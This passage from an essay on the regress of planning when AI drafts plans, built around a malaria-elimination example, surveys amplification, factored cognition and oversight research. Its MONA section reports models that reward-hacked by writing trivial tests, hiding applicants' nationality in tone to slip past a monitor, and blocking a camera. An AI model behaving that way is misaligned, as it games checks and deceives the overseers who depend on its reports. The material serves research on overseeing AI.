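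The planning regress can cause problems in two of these ways. If each set of tasks has to wait until another set has arranged it, an endless series means that no work begins, which is Ryle's problem. Even a finite series can require more work than the agency can manage. Christiano's tree has only four levels below the top, and it already takes three years of a person's time. Showing that the series is finite is therefore not enough.

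### Ever stupider planners

Philosophers of mind often end such a series by making each level less intelligent than the one above. Their series involves the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head who sees or understands for us. If he understands English by having another little man in his own head, the explanation has made no progress. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett quotes the solution from his *Brainstorms* (1978). An AI programmer divides a hard problem, such as understanding questions in English, among a team of homunculi with more limited jobs. The programmer then divides each of those jobs among even less clever homunculi. Eventually the jobs are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers, and a machine can do them.

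The same approach might work for the malaria plan. A planner for the national campaign would rely on planners for each district, which would rely on planners for each week of deliveries. The lowest level would be a routine that sorts a list by date.

But Dennett's programmer also draws a flow chart, which determines what each routine does and where it sends its results. A thousand routines that each pick the larger of two numbers won't form a system that understands English unless somebody has connected them correctly. The simplest routines need no intelligence partly because a programmer has already arranged them, so the scheme ends the regress for the running system by relying on an earlier design.

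Dennett later became unhappy with the flow chart. In 2008 he still thought his strategy was basically right, but he regretted comparing the homunculi to a committee with clear reporting lines. He had come to think that neurons compete for energy and influence, and that he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. Competition can replace some of the arranging that a flow chart would do, but the agency would have to set the terms of the competition, as evolution did for the brain.

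It's also unclear whether the parts have to be stupider than the whole. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, imagines surgeons discovering clever little men inside somebody's head. The little men would explain very well how that person avoids walking into walls, but they wouldn't explain what seeing is, since they can see too. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, argues that explanations of the mind need not use ever simpler parts. Scientists often find the same activity in a thing and in its parts. For example, it is informative to explain a piano string's vibration partly by the vibration of its molecules.

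Sober and Figdor are convincing about explanation. If five brilliant sub-planners write a malaria plan, the agency has its plan and doesn't need a theory of what planning is. But the agency split up the work for safety, and a sub-planner with as much ability and freedom as the original drafter would undo that benefit. So something like Dennett's requirement still applies, though for safety rather than explanation.

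Each planner must have a narrower range of means to choose from than the planner above it, and must leave less planning for others. It need not be "stupider", however. A sub-planner might be far better than any person at timetabling deliveries and still be safe enough, provided that deliveries are all it can arrange.

### Deciding how to decide

Economists met a similar regress when they tried to account for the effort of thinking. Working out a firm's best level of output takes effort, so the firm should weigh that effort against the gain. But the weighing takes effort too. Mongin and Walliser (1988) studied this problem in general terms in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, and Mongin later adapted their framework into a simple example.

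Mongin's firm pays the same wage to its workers and to the programmers who calculate how much it should produce. The best output depends on the wage, so at the first level the programmers prepare a rule that gives the best output for every possible wage. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions. If today's wage makes 500 units the best output, then "always make 500 units" gives the same result today at a lower cost, so the second level replaces the full rule with this simpler one. But a rule for choosing the right simple rule at each possible wage also contains many distinct decisions, so the third level replaces it with a cheaper one, and so on. Because no calculation includes its own cost, the series never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

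Mongin concluded that trying to optimise can sometimes be positively irrational. He points out that the example is special because the wage affects the costs at every level. With different assumptions about costs, the series might behave quite differently.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reached a more optimistic result with a different argument. In one of his examples, a person can take $100 or choose an option that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person knows everything needed to work out the answer but doesn't know the answer, so they have further options, such as trying to compute it, buying a book of algorithms or learning a new programming language. They may be unsure how well any of these would work, and they may have ways to find that out too.

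Lipman asked whether a list of options could ever be complete. Let U(O) be everything the person is unsure of about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be all the options available for dealing with that uncertainty, including simply acting now. A complete list would satisfy

O = D(U(O))

so that going up another level adds nothing to it. Lipman proved that such a list always exists, as long as no single computation can reveal too much. In general, the proof has to continue the series of levels beyond the ordinary infinite sequence of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The ordinary sequence is enough if there are suitable finite limits on the number of steps in a procedure, the possible results of each step and what each step can reveal.

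Nobody in Lipman's model has to work through all these levels. The economist uses the infinite series only to construct a complete description of the choice. The person looks at the options, which include thinking for longer, and takes whichever seems best. The health agency can do the same. Its staff can compare spending another week on the plan with starting to spray the north, without setting up a separate process to decide how to compare them.

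Lipman shows that somebody can consistently stop and act, which is a good answer to the charge that limited rationality makes no sense. It is less useful as a guarantee of a good plan, because the person's view of which option is best may be badly wrong. An agency that stops too early with a poor plan also satisfies his model. Philosophers are also still working on the regress of higher-order decisions, which *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) treats as one of the paradoxes that still need a solution.

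Computer scientists have an especially practical way out of the regress. A chess program that searched until it found the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It could instead choose which lines of play to examine, but that choice also takes computing time and is often harder than the original problem. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed that designers stop trying to optimise each move or computation and look for the program that does best overall on the machine it will run on, since "it is over programs that designers have control". They called this property bounded optimality.

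In one of their examples, a machine has three rules for producing an answer. One takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and one takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The deadline may come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then has to give the best answer it has found. Running the 2-second rule followed by the 5-second rule yields an average quality of 0.25, which no other sequence beats. The 7-second rule alone yields 0.21. Once a designer has worked this out, the machine runs the two rules in order every time, without having to decide which rules to use.

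Russell and Subramanian also built a "universal" program that works for many patterns of deadline. It runs a series of programs designed for longer and longer deadlines, and needs a faster machine (four times as fast in this example) to make up for the wasted steps. So a fixed procedure can do well even if its designer didn't know exactly what situation it would face.

The designer still has to do the work of designing the program, but only once, and the program may then run millions of times. The solution therefore fits the malaria plan rather badly. Russell and Subramanian note that if designers build an agent for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality is the same as choosing the best deliberation for that decision. A health agency that designs a planning procedure solely for this island's one campaign faces much the same problem as planning the campaign itself. A procedure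 for elimination campaigns in general would be more useful, since its designers could learn from many countries and share the design work among them. But Russell and Subramanian proved their results for very simple agents that get their rewards at once. They left delayed rewards for later research, and all the rewards that matter in a ten-year campaign are delayed.

### What has to be true for it to stop

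These older cases suggest two ways the planning regress could stop. The remaining planning could become easier at each level until there is hardly any left, as with Dennett's homunculi. Or the regress could reach a level that needs no further planning, because someone already has the skill, another round would change nothing, or a fixed procedure takes over.

For the planning to fade away, it has to shrink faster than it multiplies. Suppose each decision leads to b further decisions, and each of these takes a fraction r of the effort. Total effort, as a multiple of the effort for the decision at the top, is

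1 + br + (br)² + (br)³ + …

which has a finite limit of 1/(1 − br) only if br is less than 1. With Christiano's 10 consultations, each new decision has to take less than a tenth of the effort of the one before. At 5%, the total never exceeds twice the effort at the top. At 20%, the work doubles at every level, and four levels make the total 31 times as large. Mongin makes a related point about time, that even infinitely many stages could fit into a finite period if they became short quickly enough. In an office, though, even the most trivial request takes somebody a few minutes, so the series has to reach consultations that raise no new decision.

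The agency can check whether splitting the work reduces its planning. Writing a 20-step plan, with 50 kinds of task to choose from at each step, takes about 113 bits of selection. Suppose the agency divides the plan into four blocks of five steps and gives each block to a separate AI, which offers eight versions. That leaves 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, so whoever arranges the blocks makes only 12 bits of selection. Somebody also has to choose the four blocks, but the agency might use a standard template for that.

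How hard those 12 bits are to choose depends on how much the blocks affect each other. If the blocks are independent, the arranger can take the best version of each. A clerk with a reliable score for all 32 versions could do this without any planning. But if the best plans for the north and the ports both need all the spraying crews in March, the best combination may include neither. To find it, the arranger needs to know how much a month's delay would matter in each place, which means understanding the campaign as a whole. If none of the eight versions for the ports fits with any of those for the north, the arranger has to send some blocks back with new instructions, and is then planning the campaign again.

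## Can many small planners write the plan together?

An arranger who sends blocks back with new instructions has to see the whole campaign. One family of proposals is meant to avoid that requirement by having each planner arrange only the pieces directly below it. Each planner's share might then be small enough for an ordinary person to do in a day.

### A person who can consult copies

Christiano described an idealized version of this idea in 2016. He imagined a person called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement. Nobody can build it as defined, because it requires perfect imitation and an endless chain of copies, but a model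 trained to predict Hugh's answers could approximate it.

Suppose Hugh, the health agency's head of planning, has to decide which 20 tasks to run against malaria and in what order. He can't settle that in one sitting, so he asks three smaller questions. Which places keep reinfecting the rest of the island? How many villages can the spraying crews cover each month? Which tasks depend on the results of others?

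The copy that receives the question about reinfection has no information about the 20 tasks unless Hugh mentioned them. It writes three questions of its own: how many travellers arrive at each port, what share of them come from places with malaria, and where mosquitoes breed near the ports. Three more copies answer, and the copy that wrote the questions combines the answers and reports that two southern ports matter most. Hugh can now ask something he couldn't have asked before, such as whether screening passengers at those two ports would cost less than spraying around them.

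If the other two copies also ask three questions each, the tree contains 13 people, counting Hugh. Four of them choose how to split a question, and the nine at the bottom answer. Nobody outside the tree arranges the work. The series stops because the questions become easier, as with Dennett's homunculi, although here the workers are all equally clever.

The scheme assumes that Hugh is good at splitting questions. If he tends to forget that fishing boats land on open beaches as well as in ports, every copy of him will tend to forget it too, and adding more levels may never produce the missing question.

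### Training on the tree

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this picture into a training method called iterated amplification. It involves a human expert, H, and an AI agent, X, that starts out knowing nothing. A round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and asks X a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. X answers. H asks another subquestion, and this repeats a fixed number of times.
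3. H combines what X said into an answer, A.
4. X trains to produce A directly when it sees Q.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone and only easy questions get good answers. X learns those answers. H can then use X's answers to easy questions to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. H working with several copies of X stays a little ahead of X working alone, so X always has something to learn. The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still improve if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

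At first, H chooses how to split each question. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices and generates the training data in H's place. Christiano and colleagues add that once X is very sophisticated, it might even take over finding useful subquestions.

That would also hand over the goal, which is implicit in how H coordinates the copies because the method has no outside measure of a good answer. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. H might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how much risk to accept. If the model imitating H never asked which passengers a design serves badly, X would learn to leave those passengers out. The example also starts after somebody has drafted both designs.

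After training, the agent no longer uses the tree and answers Q in one go. Christiano and colleagues expect that its procedure will generally not mirror the splits it learned from. They consider this flexibility important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But the health agency would again have a single drafter, which splitting the work was meant to avoid, although this drafter would have learned from small planners.

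Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a fixed shuffle σ rearranges up to 64 items, and X has to work out where item x ends up after many repetitions. The splitting rule is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where an item is after 20 shuffles, X's helper first finds where it is after 10, then where an item starting from there would be after another 10. Iterated amplification learned all five problems and was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting rule per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

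In every experiment, the researchers replaced H with an algorithm they had written. They say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The shuffle is also unusually easy to split, because each subquestion has the same form as the original and one rule works at every level. No single rule is likely to split both "How do we eliminate malaria?" and "How many people use this port?"

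### Short-lived workers

Yudkowsky doubted that people could split up the hardest thinking in this way. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his objections, with Christiano's replies, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

Yudkowsky had heard a version from Christiano in which each simulated worker lasts for at most a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each example took a month. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning and can reach algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't understand calculus well. They might manage it by following rules for moving symbols around, if the symbols amounted to an intelligent program, but then the program would be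 doing the thinking and none of the workers would understand it.

Christiano granted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that even people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be split up, and he hoped to settle this by testing simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed.

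The malaria plan probably needs both kinds of thinking. A one-day worker can estimate the passenger numbers at a port. Noticing that March is the wrong month to start may take somebody who has spent weeks with the rainfall records, the crews' timetable and the shipping season. That person could then write the insight down for the one-day workers, who might not have reached it themselves.

### Good parts and a good whole

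Yudkowsky's other main objection, about safety, was that the system may not behave well even if every worker in it means well. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules to produce sensible replies in Chinese that he doesn't understand. Searle argued that the room as a whole doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thought that it could, which would mean that a whole can have a property its parts lack. He argued that the parts can likewise be good without the whole being good. The man in the room may be kind and sensible, but he can't influence a conversation he doesn't understand.

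The same thing could happen in Hugh's tree without any bad intentions. One copy ranks the districts by cost per infection prevented, another sends the crews to the cheapest districts first, and a third stops when the money runs out. Each answers its question sensibly, but the mountain villages get no spraying for ten years and malaria spreads back from them. No copy decided to abandon those villages, and none would have agreed to it if asked.

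Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts adding up to a good whole. He thought systems become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can still carry out harmful optimisation together, and that "we're back to square one" if they do.

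This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a large enough tree will start pursuing aims of its own. It helps less with the mountain villages, where nothing was optimising for harm and the plan failed because nobody asked who would be left out. Hugh might catch that at the top if he thinks to ask, but he sees only summaries, and the villages may not appear in them.

Yudkowsky also questioned how small the small planners are. HCH requires exact imitation, which he considered harder than outperforming the person being imitated. A program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier to build than one that imitates his play so well that a scholar can't tell the difference. By the same reasoning, an AI that can faithfully imitate an ordinary person thinking for a day must be very capable, even if the job it is given is small. Christiano agreed that nobody should count on perfect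 imitation. He hoped to have a smarter system oversee each weaker one, and to design the whole so that mistakes make it less competent but not dangerous.

### People who see one piece each

Some of this can be tested with people. The research organisation Ought studied what it called factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that different people can work on with little context.

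Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI. Nearly all the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one piece of a question tree at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or about 12 times as long. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

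Ought had also planned for human managers to decide who worked on which piece next, but this proved harder than expected, so Ought wrote an automatic scheduler with fixed rules. It never gave two people the same piece, it spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and it dealt with subquestions before the questions that depended on them. Ought thought that in the long run it would be most natural to ask the question-answering system itself, "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" This is a practical case of the planning regress, which the scheduler's fixed rules had stopped for the time being.

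A second project had people work in sequence instead of in a tree. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an Ought experiment from late 2018 in which each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to somebody new. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent about 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people and still failed, probably because nobody could find a mistake in a single line of code within ten minutes.

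One player recalled that they sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it. The best turns began with a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, so players did well when an earlier player had done some planning for them. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced, that their skills varied, and that the experiment did not include a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

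After its work on producing answers in pieces, Ought tried checking them the same way. Ought (2020) wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step of an argument. Judging the claims without this breakdown did no better than chance, while judging the steps separately did better across a range of settings. Researcher Wei Dai, commenting under Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, found the results not very conclusive and asked whether any more had followed.

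These trials are weak evidence about present-day AI. An AI model can read ten pages in seconds, so a limit that stopped a relay player may hardly affect it. The benefit of a clear next step seems more likely to apply to AI too.

### A million steps with a supplied strategy

Tiny workers had their most striking success in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

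Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were badly formatted or too long, since these tended to come from a confused model. If each answer is right with probability p, the winner needs a lead of k votes and there are s moves, the chance of a perfect run is roughly

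(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 99.9% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Without voting, the first mistake would come after about 1,000 moves on average. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true, and one awkward move took 18 votes to settle. But the system finished without an error.

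Meyerson and colleagues gave the small agents the strategy in every prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. They note that language models usually suggest this method themselves when nobody supplies one, but they deliberately set aside whether models can find a strategy in order to test whether they can carry out clear instructions. The million agents therefore executed a two-sentence strategy and did none of the planning.

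A smaller experiment in the same paper let the agents choose the splits. Given a multiplication, some agents proposed ways to break it into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. The system then did the same to each part, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. The small planners chose how to divide each multiplication, but people still decided that every split would have two parts, how deep the splitting could go, and how the votes would work.

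Voting is less clearly useful when the best split is unusual than it is for multiplication, which has one right answer and several well-known ways to reach it. In the multiplication system, the agents propose 2k − 1 candidate splits before voting, and the first split to collect k votes wins, so k = 3 means five candidates. If only one agent in 100 would think of organising the malaria plan around the ports, that idea has about a 5% chance of being among the five, and if it isn't, more voting on those candidates can't select it.

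### Learning to design the planner

Other researchers have automated the next level up, deciding how an agent will plan. In *TodoEvolve*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write a new planning system for each task. Each system specifies how the subtasks connect, how the first plan is made, when the agent revises it, and how instructions reach the agent doing the work. The model might set up several parallel searches for one question and a strict sequence for another.

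Liu and colleagues began the training with seven planning systems that people had designed. They broke these into standard components and had an AI combine the components into a new system for each question. They ran each new system and kept it only if its final answer matched the known correct one, which produced 3,360 training examples. They then trained the model on 2,000 pairs of systems, teaching it to prefer the one that succeeded, or the cheaper one if both did. Their cost formula includes a "bureaucracy penalty", which rises with the amount spent on planning relative to execution.

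Custom planning raised scores on GAIA, a test of multi-step questions for AI assistants. An agent running GPT-5 mini scored 55.75% with its usual planning and 72.12% with a custom planning system. Another comparison used text-only GAIA questions of medium difficulty and gave all the planners the same underlying model. *TodoEvolve* scored 57%, and the best fixed planner scored 30%. *TodoEvolve* cost about ten times as much per question as that planner, although some of the other fixed planners cost about as much as *TodoEvolve* and scored lower.

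People still chose the four-part scheme, the components, the training questions, the cost formula and the test of success. The results don't rule out that another model might learn to design the four-part scheme too. But it would also need a way to tell good designs from bad ones, which the known answers provided in this case. The health agency has no equivalent, because it can't run 3,360 ten-year malaria campaigns and keep the plans that worked.

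The same pattern holds when an AI designs a whole team. In *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026), one model proposes which agents a team should have, which tools each can use and which agents can communicate with each other. It then revises the design based on the team's quality and safety scores. People define the scoring scales, decide how much safety counts relative to quality, and set the number of rounds. They also limit each run to 50 messages and tool uses, which discourages complicated designs without forbidding them.

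### Ten thousand agents

Suppose that a team of 10,000 AI agents finds a proof for a famous open problem in mathematics within a few days. Mathematicians would have set the goal when they stated the problem. They would also have supplied part of the strategy if the agents built on an existing approach.

We can't tell from the number of agents how they divide the work. They could take instructions from one central planner, pass subquestions to each other as in HCH, or make thousands of separate attempts at the same proof. Only the HCH-like arrangement would be an example of many small planners writing a plan together. In all three cases, though, the agents would have an exact target and a computer check of the finished proof, neither of which the health agency can offer its planners.

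## Can the regress end in human judgement?

The health agency can't give its planners an exact target or a computer check, but it has staff who know the island. If a staff member can decide what to do next without first planning how to decide, the regress stops there. Ryle thought skilled people do this all the time. The amount of planning left to the AI depends on which part of the work the staff keep.

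### Writing, choosing or setting the terms

The staff could write the plan themselves, as in Yudkowsky's original arrangement. This ends the regress, because an experienced planner can start with the ports without first planning how to think about them. The AI then carries out the 20 tasks but does not choose them. As before, the drawback is that the staff will consider only a few of the possible sequences. They may also ask the AI for advice, and an official who asks whether to clear the ports or the northern districts first has handed over some of the planning.

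Alternatively, the staff could choose among drafts written by the AI. Their choice settles which plan the agency adopts, but something still has to produce the drafts, so the regress ends in human judgement only if the drafter needs no further planner. The AI still composes the plan, and may keep most of the real authority too. The staff can reject all eight drafts, but to get a better ninth they have to explain what was wrong, and the more precisely they explain it, the closer they come to writing the plan themselves.

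The smallest job for people is to set the goal, the constraints and the rule for stopping. The agency might ask for a plan that eliminates malaria within ten years, stays within budget and moves nobody from their home. It might tell the AI to stop at the first draft that reviewers score at 7 out of 10, or after three weeks. Arbital's page on safe plan identification describes a fuller version of this job, in which people also question the AI afterwards to verify that its plan is acceptable.

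A stopping rule guarantees that the planning finishes, but people then decide only where it starts and when it stops. The AI does all the selecting and ordering in between, so the regress ends in the AI's planning. People's constraints also cover only what they thought to write down. Releasing gene-drive mosquitoes, for example, would satisfy a rule against moving people from their homes and might stay within a budget, even if people would have forbidden it had they thought of it.

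### An AI that guesses the instruction

Even when people write the plan, they may not have to be present. Christiano's pseudo-genie, discussed on Arbital, usually predicts the instruction a person would give and acts on the prediction, which keeps the number of consultations from growing exponentially.

His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction, or if the ordinary genie, with real people giving the orders, would have failed catastrophically too. He thought this was obvious. The claim offers limited comfort, because no predictor is always accurate.

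Christiano's strong claim was that if the person behaves sensibly, the AI's predictions of that person can cause a disaster only when they look obviously and badly wrong. Predicting that the agency's director would send 40 spraying crews instead of 45 is an ordinary error that would not ruin the campaign. Christiano thought that even a fairly crude model of people would avoid predicting that the director would order something lethal. He also expected that a trained classifier could flag most of the instructions a person would vigorously object to. He set aside one case, in which the AI believes that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human.

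Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", and one of his conditions was that people behave the same way whether or not they have seen the earlier rounds. If the pseudo-genie first calls the director at order 100, the director won't remember why the crews left the north, as someone who had given the first 99 orders would, and may have to rely on the AI to explain.

His main objection to the strong claim concerned the word "obviously". He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls. The AI reasonably infers "red" from the first nine cases, but this is obviously wrong to anyone who can see the balls. The barrels stand for questions of value or philosophy whose answers don't follow from earlier answers. In the malaria campaign, the director might approve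 nine forceful measures in a row and then refuse to spray a village that has voted against it.

Small errors can also add up even when none of them looks foolish on its own. For example, an AI never asks the question about the ports because a real person would seldom ask it in any one round. Yudkowsky was particularly worried about gradual drift over very many rounds, where there is no single round in which the AI should have known better.

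The pseudo-genie could fix some of this simply by drawing responses at random according to its estimated probabilities, instead of always choosing the most likely one. It would then bring up the ports roughly as often as a real director. But this doesn't help with the tenth barrel, because the estimates there are wrong. Occasionally consulting a person doesn't help much either. If the AI consults someone one time in 20 and the campaign contains a single decision like the tenth barrel, there is a 95% chance that the AI makes that decision alone.

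Christiano concluded that a strictly superhuman AI would not need actual humans to be involved. People would matter only while they had abilities that the AI lacked, especially in reasoning about other people. On this view, designers could eventually replace the human planner. Yudkowsky agreed that early genies would need people for their abilities, but he thought people would still supply later ones with something else, such as their values and their reluctance to give in to blackmail. An AI could answer well-specified questions far better than people and still give itself the wrong directives.

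Their disagreement was narrower than it looks. Yudkowsky granted that if a genie could predict its orders reliably and completely, and people could know this, turning it into a pseudo-genie would be comparatively easy. But he doubted that the genies worth building would predict that well at the most critical points. So both men could accept that people are replaceable in decisions that resemble earlier ones. The director's hundredth delivery schedule is probably one of these, but the refusal to spray the village isn't, and nobody can list the exceptions beforehand. This is a reason to have someone read the AI's work throughout the campaign, rather than wait for the AI to notice that it should consult a person.

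### Short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

A more recent proposal, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), keeps human foresight in the AI's training so that the AI has less reason to learn strategies people can't follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind and describe it in *MONA* (2025).

The method modifies reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high numerical reward. Such an AI may learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that need several steps, where an early step does nothing wrong by itself but sets up an undeserved reward later. Training goes like this:

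1. The AI takes one step, such as writing one answer or making one move.
2. An overseer estimates how useful that step will be later on, without seeing what it leads to. The estimate becomes an approval score.
3. Training adds the approval score to any immediate reward, and makes the step more or less likely in future.
4. The AI takes its next step, and training scores that step separately. Nothing that happens later changes the score of the earlier step.

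If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, ordinary training chooses the first step to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA replaces all the later terms with the overseer's approval of the first step, a₁:

r₁ + a₁

Ordinary training therefore reinforces any first step that leads to a large reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA reinforces a step only if it earns an immediate reward or the overseer understands why it is worth taking. Suppose an AI for the health agency proposes roadside checkpoints. Ordinary training would reinforce the proposal if malaria cases fell afterwards. Under MONA, the overseer would have to think in advance that checkpoints were a good idea.

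Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that bad code could pass, so it earned high measured reward even though its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

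The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant doubtfully, and the monitor hardly ever flagged this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's performance collapsed. The MONA model performed the same after the swap, scoring about as well as is possible without using nationality.

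The third was a small grid on which an AI had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the AI could block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data. Ordinary training produced the camera trick 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

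In these settings the AI's long-range planning comes from the overseer, so MONA can end the regress in human judgement if the overseer is a person. It also limits the AI to roughly what the overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limit with "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder until the game ended, so an overseer would hardly have approved it. The equivalent for the health agency would be a brilliant sequence of tasks that no malaria expert can see the point of. Because of this limit, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They designed it for much more capable systems, whose reward hacking people might be unable to detect.

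A further limit, which matters more for plan-writing, is that MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, and a 12-page malaria plan that an AI writes in one go is one step. If the plan is bad but looks excellent, the overseer will approve it and training will reinforce it. MONA also leaves the AI with an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The agency might have the AI propose one task at a time, with an overseer who judges how each task would serve the whole ten-year campaign.

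How much this requires of the overseer depends on how approval works. In the strictest version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the job themselves, so they need a complete plan in mind. In a looser version, the overseer judges how useful the step would be if the AI carried on from there. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main comparisons. An overseer could also consult a prediction market or commission a research team, at the risk of approving something that the experts understood and the overseer didn't.

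Approval has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer beforehand, not on its results. The agency could run each proposed task through a computer model of the epidemic and approve whatever brought cases down, but a similar approach failed in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the AI finish each case and used the outcome as the approval score. The AI learned to send its hints to the copy, and the hidden nationality came back. If approval can't depend on results, the overseer's own foresight is the only safeguard against a step that merely seems good.

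Human overseers are slow and expensive, so Heath tried training a model to replace them. With the best version, the AI did not block the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training. The run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an AI that has barely learned to push a box is unlikely to have learned to block a camera. It remains open whether a trained overseer can supply enough foresight without allowing the hacks to return.

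### How often people catch a flawed plan

Overseers who approve steps and choosers who approve drafts both need to notice what is wrong with a plan before anyone carries it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An AI assistant running GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday jobs, such as paying a credit-card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out in a simulation, and the rest could not.

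All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the plan and the group. These figures slightly understate how well participants judged the plans, because He and colleagues counted any plan without full marks as flawed. The credit-card plan was counted as flawed, but the assistant working alone still got the right result from it 78% of the time.

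The currency plan is a clearer test. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one. The unedited plan never led to the right result, yet only 11% to 20% of the people who saw it distrusted it. Editing raised the success rate to between 10% and 13%.

Editing also made good plans worse. The three good plans started with a perfect quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. In the alarm task, the assistant succeeded about 92% of the time with the original plan and about 78% of the time with the edited ones. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and this was the right policy for half of the tasks.

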